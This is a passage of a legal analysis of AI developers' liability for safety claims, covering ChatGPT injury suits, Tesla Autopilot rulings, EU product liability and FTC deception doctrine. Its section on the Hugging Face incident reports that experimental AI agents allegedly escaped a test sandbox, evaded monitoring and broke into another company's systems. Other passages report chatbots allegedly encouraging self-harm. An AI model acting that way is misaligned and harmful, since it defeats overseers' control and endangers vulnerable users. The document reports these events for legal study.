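On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge ordered *Raine* coordinated with 11 other suits, despite the Raine family's opposition (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order paused all 12 until a judge took charge of the group. Five of the eight cases in the original motion involved deaths, and two of the people who died were under 18, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

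*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more private suits on October 14, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the group. One of the October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the organization behind many of these cases. Eight states also sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly over its safety claims. In another new case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her medication before her death (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

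In its November 2025 answer in *Raine*, OpenAI denied responsibility and cited its terms, which bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. Such terms cannot waive a valid product liability claim, but they can support an argument that the user misused the product or shared the blame. That argument is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and it is highly foreseeable that a teenager will ignore an age rule. A California statute quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

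### Safety documents as evidence of knowledge

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his religious delusions and encouraged him before he attempted suicide in March 2025. He relies largely on OpenAI's own publications to argue that the company knew of the danger. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" than in long ones. That October, it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning.

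These claims are scoped, and plaintiffs can misread them as easily as customers can. Tech Justice Law drops some of the scope conditions. OpenAI reported that a model gave the desired response only 27% of the time in challenging mental health conversations. Lines's lawyers infer that GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of "critical mental health interactions". But the figure came from deliberately difficult tests and, by the lawyers' own account, from models later than the one Lines used. They also put 0.07% of 800 million users at about 800,000, but it is 560,000.

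Timing is a bigger problem for Lines. OpenAI published both posts months after his suicide attempt, so they are only indirect evidence of what it knew in March 2025. He would need internal records to show that staff already knew the safeguards weakened over time. Someone injured after October 2025 could use the posts much more directly. Lines also cites OpenAI's later improvements. California courts do not admit such improvements to prove negligence, but may admit them in a strict liability case to help show that a safer design was feasible.

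His more direct argument is about ChatGPT's design and does not depend on what OpenAI promised. He alleges that ChatGPT could already end or refuse requests that might infringe copyright, and that OpenAI could have done the same for conversations about suicide. A jury might doubt the comparison, since abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person could be dangerous.

Plaintiffs can also use what a developer leaves out of its documentation. In Edelson's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff, who did not use ChatGPT in the events at issue, alleges that her former boyfriend used it to produce false psychological reports about her while he stalked her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system shut down his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and an employee then had it restored. Her lawyers point out that none of OpenAI's system cards or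 safety documents mentioned this category of alert. The omission is weak evidence that the product was dangerous, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its alarms. The alert itself is much stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew about this user.

A warning on ChatGPT's screen could not have protected her. She needed OpenAI to restrict his account or contact her, and the law is unsettled on whether a developer has a duty to do either for a stranger. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

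### Tesla's warnings and its marketing

In a case about driving software, a jury weighed the software's careful written limits against its bolder marketing. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver assistance. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

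The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida described Tesla's warnings in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025). Drivers saw a message to keep their hands on the wheel each time they switched on automatic steering. The manual limited that feature to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. McGee, the driver, testified that he had known it was his job to watch the road and respond to stop signs.

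But Tesla's software let McGee use Autopilot on a rural road that the manual ruled out. The system had also suspended his use of Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattention, and he often got around a suspension by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his access. Before he bought the car, Tesla had run a commercial claiming that "the car is driving itself". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, although he thought he had probably watched Tesla videos online, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

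The court dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before trial because Tesla owed the two victims no direct duty that could support it, according to WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. Neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The jury heard claims of defective design and failure to warn. Before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs argued Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot so that it worked only on suitable roads.

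In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. It had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, but the driver in that case had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Two people were standing beside a parked car, and a warning to McGee did not protect them.

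Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that it had given extensive warnings, that a lack of warnings had not caused the crash, and that the court should have excluded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and also claims that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to cancel the award or apply a three-to-one limit, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the limit applies to Tesla's $43 million share of compensatory damages, the total it owes would fall to about $172 million.

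The verdict does not show how much the marketing mattered to the jurors, who could have found against Tesla on the design alone. The gap between the limit in the manual and the limit in the software is more useful to AI developers. A developer that writes "not intended for users under 18" but has no working age check is in much the same position as Tesla was.

The warnings did have some effect. McGee understood that he had to watch the road, which helps explain why Tesla carried only a third of the fault.

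### Why disclaimers helped OpenAI in a defamation case

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win a case, but the claim was for damage to a reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial.

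The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him it could not open his link, and OpenAI had warned users that its output might be wrong. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent and no damages that Walters could recover.

Defamation depends on what a reader understands a statement to mean, so a disclaimer can defeat part of the claim. An injury claim has no such requirement for a disclaimer to defeat. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes can still be hurt by a conversation that encourages self-harm, and the usual disclaimer doesn't mention that danger because it warns only about factual errors.

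Part of the decision could still help a developer in an injury case. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors when deciding whether the company had been negligent. Those efforts are also relevant to negligence in other cases, but they are not a defense to a strict liability claim.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some questions that remain uncertain in American law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and defines software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the rules, say this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

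Member states have until the same date to transpose the directive into national law. They have moved at different speeds. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a state that misses the deadline, the claim would rest on existing national law. Courts there would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they could.

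A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. A system card, a launch post and an on-screen notice could form part of the presentation. A specific promise of safety can raise the standard, and a clear limit on the intended use may lower it somewhat. But under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong.

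Article 15 bars companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, and the injured person does not have to prove fault. Someone who presents a plausible case can also ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

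Developers still have a substantial argument that a chatbot's answer is not a product, because the recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare a chatbot's answer with that tip, but the comparison is weaker because the software produces the answer and its design determines which requests it refuses. The court in *Garcia* drew a similar distinction between content and design, and European courts will have to decide where to draw the line.

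Model M's developer released it in August 2026, before the new rules start to apply, so a claim over that version would fall under the old directive. That directive also barred contractual exclusions of liability and treated presentation as a factor, but it left unclear whether software was a product. If a substantially changed version replaces Model M in the spring, the new rules could apply to that version.

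### The specimen claims after an injury

Suppose a 15-year-old student uses the study assistant built on Model M, receives self-harm instructions and is injured. She has never seen the system card.

Specimen (a), the report of 970 refusals in 1,000 requests, does not work as a warning to the injured person, because it never reached her. It may work as a warning to the company that built the assistant, which learned from it that the model fails on about 3% of such requests. The model's developer can argue that the company should bear a large share of the blame because it could have added a filter. If the count is right, nobody can sue over (a) as a misrepresentation.

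The same sentence is also the student's best evidence, because it proves that the developer knew about the 30 failures before release. Knowledge alone does not make the design defective, so she would still have to show that a reasonable alternative existed or, in California, that the model was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. The $15,000 filter the company bought afterwards would help her show that a safer version was affordable. A developer's own comparison of settings, such as Anthropic's self-harm results for its API and its consumer site, can serve the same purpose, although Anthropic could reply that the business using the API is responsible for adding safeguards.

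With (b), "In 300 test conversations we saw no case in which it encouraged self-harm", the developer has better evidence of its own state of mind, because it looked for the danger and saw none. Her lawyer would answer that a careful company would have run far more than 300 conversations before offering the model to schools. If a salesperson had told the school that the model "never encourages self-harm", and the school had given it to students for that reason, she might have a claim under section 402B, whose commentary accepts reliance by a buyer who passes the product on. In the EU, (b) would help the developer less, since liability does not require fault. In member states that keep the defense, a developer can plead that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that knowledge includes everyone's, not just what its own testers saw.

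Specimen (c), "We believe the risk of serious harm to users is low", contains no warning. Because it states an opinion, it is unlikely to support a misrepresentation claim unless the developer did not believe it. It could still count against the developer under the reasoning in *Stevens*, because a parent who reads that the risk is low may take the real warnings less seriously. It would also give the parent's lawyer a reason to demand the assessment behind the belief.

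In most cases, it would be a mistake for a developer to respond to this risk by publishing less. The 30 failures would still be in its test records, which her lawyer could obtain, and a jury would then learn that the developer had known about them and told no one. In California, she could seek punitive damages if she had clear and convincing evidence that the developer had consciously disregarded users' safety, and concealment would help her prove it. The developer would have a good answer to that claim if it had published the failures, fixed what it reasonably could and put a plain warning in front of users. Publishing the failures and then selling the model to schools unchanged would make the claim easier to prove.

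## When do consumer protection authorities treat a qualified claim as deceptive?

A consumer protection authority can act on a misleading safety claim before the product has hurt anyone. It does not have to prove that the developer meant to mislead, or that any particular customer relied on the claim. The FTC enforces the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in section 5 of the FTC Act. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and at least ten states are now suing OpenAI, mostly under those laws.

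### The FTC's test

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if it says or omits something material to what they buy or do, in a way that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances.

A reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, because the FTC has to show only that the claim misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. It would judge a claim about a chatbot for teenagers by how teenagers and their parents, rather than engineers, read it.

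Arguing that a safety claim was immaterial rarely helps a company defend it, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety matter to buyers. The company can try to prove otherwise, but few companies want to argue that safety does not matter to their customers.

The FTC judges a claim by its net impression, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), Kraft had promoted the calcium in its cheese slices by advertising that each slice was made from five ounces of milk. That was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. Kraft later added a small note to its print advertisements giving the correct proportion. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements were misleading, even with the note.

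In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the company had mailed $3.50 checks to small businesses and consumers. According to the small print on the back, anyone who cashed one agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. The small print was accurate, but most people saw only a check, and the court held that the mailing was deceptive.

A disclosure can limit a claim but cannot contradict it. It must also be hard to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. In its 2013 guidance on online advertising, the FTC told companies to put a disclosure that is integral to a claim right next to it, not behind a link, especially for some health and safety information.

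This rule affects AI developers because they often put the claim in a launch post and the scope conditions in a linked system card. The claim "Refused 97% of self-harm requests in our pre-release tests" includes its own limit. If the launch post says "Model M keeps teenagers safe" and only the system card mentions the tests, the limit probably comes too late for most readers.

### The evidence behind "tests show"

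Under the FTC's 1984 statement on substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Tests run afterwards do not excuse the original claim. How much evidence the company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim would cause, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For a claim about self-harm and children, the possible harm is severe and the tests are fairly cheap, so the FTC would expect a good deal of evidence.

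A company that says "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the evidence it claims to have, and that evidence must be good enough to satisfy scientists in the field. By mentioning tests, the company sets its own standard of proof, whereas a vague claim leaves room to argue about how much proof was reasonable.

A company can also deceive readers by leaving out unfavorable results. The pomegranate juice seller POM Wonderful advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque based on a study of 19 patients. By the time some of the advertisements ran, the company knew that a study of 289 people had found no significant difference at the end. The FTC found POM's health advertising deceptive, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that finding in 2015. POM had also described its research with words such as "promising" and "initial", but the FTC gave them little weight because,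 in otherwise glowing advertisements, they sounded more like praise than limits on the claims.

Specimen (a), "In pre-release tests at default settings, Model M refused 970 of 1,000 requests for self-harm instructions", is a claim about a test. To support the literal claim, the developer needs only to have run the test as described, and to have chosen the requests and graded the answers in ways competent evaluators could accept.

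An authority could still treat (a) as deceptive because of what it implies. Suppose the developer puts the sentence in an advertisement for parents and has an unpublished test in which 40% of long conversations went wrong. Many parents would take the advertisement to mean that the product handles a suicidal teenager well. The unpublished test contradicts that, so the developer's position would be much like POM's. The same sentence would be fine in a system card that reports both tests.

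Specimen (b), "In 300 test conversations we saw no case in which it encouraged self-harm", is riskier in advertising. The developer has the 300 conversations it cites, but a parent could easily read the sentence as a claim about the product in general, which 300 conversations cannot support. The FTC would have to show that a significant minority of reasonable readers take the broader meaning. It can sometimes show this from the advertisement itself, and otherwise with a survey. The experiments on "up to" claims suggest that such a survey would often support the FTC's case. The developer could reduce the risk by adding, in the same type, "A test this small could miss a problem that happens in one conversation in a hundred."

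EU law puts more of the burden of proof on the company than US law does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29), like the Digital Content Directive, protects consumers. Under it, factually correct information can still mislead if the overall presentation deceives, which is close to the American rule. But courts and authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims, and treat them as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. In the United States, the FTC has to prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis for its claims.

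### AI cases that authorities have closed

In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising an accuracy rate it could not support. Workado claimed 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent tests, barely better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was built to classify only academic writing effectively.

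Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final that August. The company may not claim that such a product is effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. It paid nothing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

According to the FTC, Workado's main fault was failing to state the scope of its accuracy claim. The claim "98% accurate on academic abstracts" might have been lawful if a sound test supported it. The omission was material because the narrower claim would have sold fewer subscriptions to people checking blog posts.

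The FTC had taken a similar position on bias in a settlement with IntelliVision, finalised in January 2025. IntelliVision had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias", a claim that is hard to substantiate for any statistical system, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence for it.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 representative summaries without a severe error to support such a rate, and someone competent would have to check them all.

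Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said that its figures were accurate. In a September 2024 settlement under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, it agreed for five years to explain clearly what any such measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor check it. It must also tell customers about the limits and known harmful uses of its products. It paid no penalty. In effect, Texas required the company to publish its scope conditions. The state considered that a number without explanation could deceive even the company's buyers, which were hospitals with far more expertise than a typical consumer.

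California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state, took a case against Tesla much further. State law bars these companies from misleading advertising. In 2022, the department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In its defense, Tesla relied on fine print stating that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

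The department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the advertising and so could not correct it. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge agreed that Tesla had misled consumers. She treated the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" as plainly false, since a reasonable buyer would think the car could travel without the driver's constant attention. "Autopilot" was more ambiguous, but she found it misleading too.

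The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses for 30 days. The department adopted her findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to comply. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and that it would not suspend the licenses. Tesla has since asked a court to overturn the finding of false advertising.

Of these cases, only Tesla's produced findings after a contested hearing, so it is the best evidence of how a tribunal treats accurate fine print. Everyone sees a product's name, but the name doesn't include the conditions. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra raises a similar question with its claim to the "most intelligent and aligned model". If a significant minority of buyers think "aligned" means the model reliably does what people tell it to, the careful qualifications in the system card may not help OpenAI. OpenAI could answer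 that "aligned" is a technical term, that "most" is only a comparison, and that its tests support that comparison.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT's advertising

A state can often seek penalties for a company's first deceptive claim. The FTC generally has to obtain an order first, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. All the state suits against OpenAI are pending, and no court has tested the allegations described below.

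Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida's courts interpret the act much as the FTC interprets section 5, asking whether a "representation, omission, or practice" is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

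The statements Florida attacks appeared in places that ordinary people see. They include:

- a page on OpenAI's website that describes safety as "core to our mission"
- LinkedIn posts that, according to Florida, assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers
- advertisements in which people use ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, fix cars and write self-care plans
- social media posts that Florida says encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with their healthcare
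- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

Florida alleges that these advertisements never mentioned that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate. As its main example, it says the company cut the testing of GPT-4o from months to one week so it could launch a day before a Google release. The complaint's list of deceptive representations does not mention a system card.

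These allegations differ considerably in strength. A statement that safety is core to a company's mission is close to puffery, and Florida would have trouble proving it false. The farm advertisement is harder to judge, because it shows a real kind of use and by 2026 most adults had probably heard that chatbots make mistakes. An assurance that a product is safe for teenagers is much more specific. It is a safety claim addressed to parents, who are likely to act on it, so it is the kind of claim the FTC's test was designed for.

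OpenAI warns people inside ChatGPT that the chatbot can make mistakes, but this may not be a defense against a complaint about advertising. Under federal law, a company can be liable for getting a customer's attention with a misleading advertisement even if it corrects the impression before the customer pays. The warning also covers only factual errors, not the dangers to teenagers.

OpenAI stated in its 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report, a document much like a system card, that the model might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes". The Florida Attorney General cites this as proof that the company had known of the danger for years. OpenAI can reply that it hid nothing because it published the risk. The report is good evidence of what OpenAI knew, but it disclosed the risk only to people who read it, and few parents looking at a LinkedIn post in 2026 had done so.

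The state is not always careful with scope conditions itself. As evidence that ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable", it cites a study in which about 45% of answers about world events contained errors, but that figure combines results from several companies' chatbots.

In its suit against OpenAI, Florida seeks penalties, repayment and a change in what the company tells people. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the requests include an order to stop OpenAI "continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe". A court would have to make such an order more precise, because almost any statement about safety features could breach it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment (Fortune, 2026).

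### The eight state suits of October

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts, each under its own consumer protection law. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict how minors use ChatGPT. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana allege that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. The Arizona Attorney General's press release makes this accusation in its headline, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

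The safety claim at issue is broader than any test result. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while it undermined safety in pursuit of profit. Like Workado's 98% figure, "adequately tested" is a claim about evidence, but it is much harder to disprove because nobody has agreed how much testing is adequate. A state would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI broke a specific promise, such as by skipping a published procedure.

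The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Orders about design and age checks would do much more than correct the advertising. That may be why several of the states combine deception claims with claims about warnings and harm to children.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also repeated its rules on age and parental consent and said that outside experts review its policies and the model's behavior. OpenAI described its safeguards for teenagers as "designed to reduce exposure" to self-harm and other dangerous content. It also wants policies that cover the whole industry rather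 than one company.

"Designed to reduce" is a scoped claim because it describes a purpose, not a result. A parent might not notice, as a lawyer would, that it does not promise success. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, had said the week before that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended. If OpenAI knew that when it used the phrase, the question under the FTC's test would be whether parents took the phrase to mean that the protections work.

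OpenAI could also argue that the allegations predate a change to its product. The Associated Press noted that they may all concern events before August, when the company introduced its version for teenagers. Changing the product does not excuse an earlier misleading claim, but it could persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is any less dangerous.

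### The Hugging Face incident and California's suit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They told the company to preserve records, including those on its public statements about the intrusion and on its procedures for safe testing. Six of the signing states joined the October suits, and Florida had already sued. The Alabama Attorney General is investigating whether OpenAI broke that state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

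On November 16, California filed the first state suit to focus on the incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as misleading advertising, and allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation. A public nuisance claim does not require anyone to have been misled.

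California says that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had suitable safeguards throughout development, including robust model monitoring and research environments secure enough to contain the models. The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies and missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face reported it. The state paraphrases the assurances in the complaint's introduction without naming the documents they came from. Their exact wording will matter, because "we monitor our models" and "we monitor all our models at all times" require different evidence.

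An unqualified claim that a test environment is secure needs a reasonable basis, and the more warning signs the company had, the weaker that basis was. The incident alone does not prove that OpenAI deceived anyone, because a company can honestly describe an environment as secure and later discover a flaw in it. But the state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, an assurance would be much harder to defend if OpenAI published it after dozens of those incidents had already happened.

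Only OpenAI's own records could show whether staff were watching the experiments. Unlike researchers, the attorney general has subpoena powers, but alleges that the company has so far handed over little beyond blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

Materiality may be the weakest part of the case. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but a bank deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its systems probably would. A company that loses control of agents in its own laboratory might also misjudge the ones it sells. So the state has a stronger argument about business customers than about most individuals. Hugging Face's losses fit the nuisance claim more easily than the deception claim, because the agents caused them rather than any assurance.

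OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. None of this addresses whether the earlier assurances were accurate. The fact that other companies face the same problem does not excuse a misleading statement, though it could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the time.

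### The nonprofit groups' suit

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, brought a broader case in San Francisco that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they cite the companies' own frank statements about risk as evidence. They quote the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and argue that the companies are building systems they admit they cannot reliably control. These allegations are also untested.

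A developer cannot defeat this kind of claim by showing that it warned everyone. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful and unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can be unfair even if the company fully discloses it. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission, so the groups may be able to meet it.

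### Was the statement accurate, an opinion or simply unread?

A developer's most natural defense is that its statement was accurate when read with its qualification. This defense works when readers see the qualification together with the claim. It failed for Tesla, whose fine print contradicted the headline, but it would probably succeed for specimen (a) in a system card.

A harder case arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI transparency law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report, where it said that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with an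 ability to work independently for long periods.

Ambiguity is a poor defense in deception law, because a company is liable for a false meaning that reasonable readers take from its wording. OpenAI's better argument is that most readers of a safety framework are specialists, who might be expected to check the report for the model in question. That argument weakens if OpenAI quotes the framework in its marketing.

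Phrasing a claim as an opinion protects developers less than they may hope. In its 1983 statement, the FTC said it could act on an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if it misrepresents its basis, or if people reasonably take it as fact. Specimen (c), "We believe the risk of serious harm to users is low", could be deceptive on any of these grounds. For example, if the only evidence behind it was the 300 conversations in (b), the FTC could argue that (c) misrepresents its basis. The developer would face less legal risk if it gave its reasons alongside the belief, as developers often do in system cards.

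Developers probably can't defend a false claim by arguing that consumers never read the document. The FTC has brought many cases over false statements in privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. In 2020, it accused Zoom, the video-call company, of falsely claiming to protect meetings with end-to-end encryption. Some of those claims appeared in a technical white paper and in guides for healthcare customers. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations. A misstated refusal rate in a system card or a false security claim on a trust center page is similar to the claims in these cases.

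The argument has some force when the dispute is about an implied meaning. Page 140 of a system card may be read only by a few engineers, who are less likely than parents to mistake a test result for a promise. In most states, private plaintiffs must also show that the statement affected them, so a system card they never read is of little use to them. A lawsuit over such a document is therefore a greater risk to the developer when it comes from an attorney general than when it comes from customers.

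### Is a system card commercial speech?

The First Amendment does not protect commercial speech, roughly speech that promotes a sale, if it is misleading. It gives much stronger protection to speech on public issues, even when the speaker gets facts wrong. A developer could therefore argue that a system card contributes to scientific and public debate, and that a consumer protection authority cannot police it like an advertisement.

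*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the main obstacle to this argument in California. Critics had accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in its Asian factories. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, alleging that Nike's statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation.

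California's supreme court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three and set out a three-part test. The speaker must be in business, the audience must be likely buyers or people such as reporters who may influence them, and the content must be factual statements about the speaker's products or operations, made to promote sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

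A system card satisfies most of this test. A company that sells access to the model publishes it, usually on launch day, and it contains facts about the product. Its readers include business customers and journalists whose reports influence other buyers. The developer's best argument is that the card isn't meant to promote sales, since many system cards describe failures at length and some laws now require developers to publish safety information. But a company can also use candor to sell, especially to cautious corporate buyers.

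Courts outside California may give scientific writing more protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York refused to let a drug company sue a rival over a journal article's conclusions on an unsettled scientific question. A year later, in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure*, another allowed a plastics company to sue over similar scientific claims because its rival had put them in sales material. Competitors, not public authorities, brought both suits. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a refusal rate could have more protection in a technical report than in a launch post that repeats it.

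Different parts of a system card may also deserve different treatment. Specimens (a) and (b) are factual statements about a product on sale, and a California court would probably treat them as commercial speech. A chapter on whether future models might deceive their developers is much closer to public debate. A risk report on a company's research, published separately from any launch, falls somewhere in between.

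*Kasky* applies more closely to California's suit against OpenAI than to most claims about ChatGPT's answers, because both cases concern what a company said about its own operations rather than its product's performance. Nike described how its factories treated workers, and OpenAI allegedly gave assurances about how it monitored and contained its experiments. OpenAI could argue that those assurances were part of a national debate about AI safety and had little to do with selling subscriptions. The three dissenting judges in *Kasky* might have accepted that argument, but the majority's decision is still California law.

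## When does a carefully worded safety statement mislead investors?

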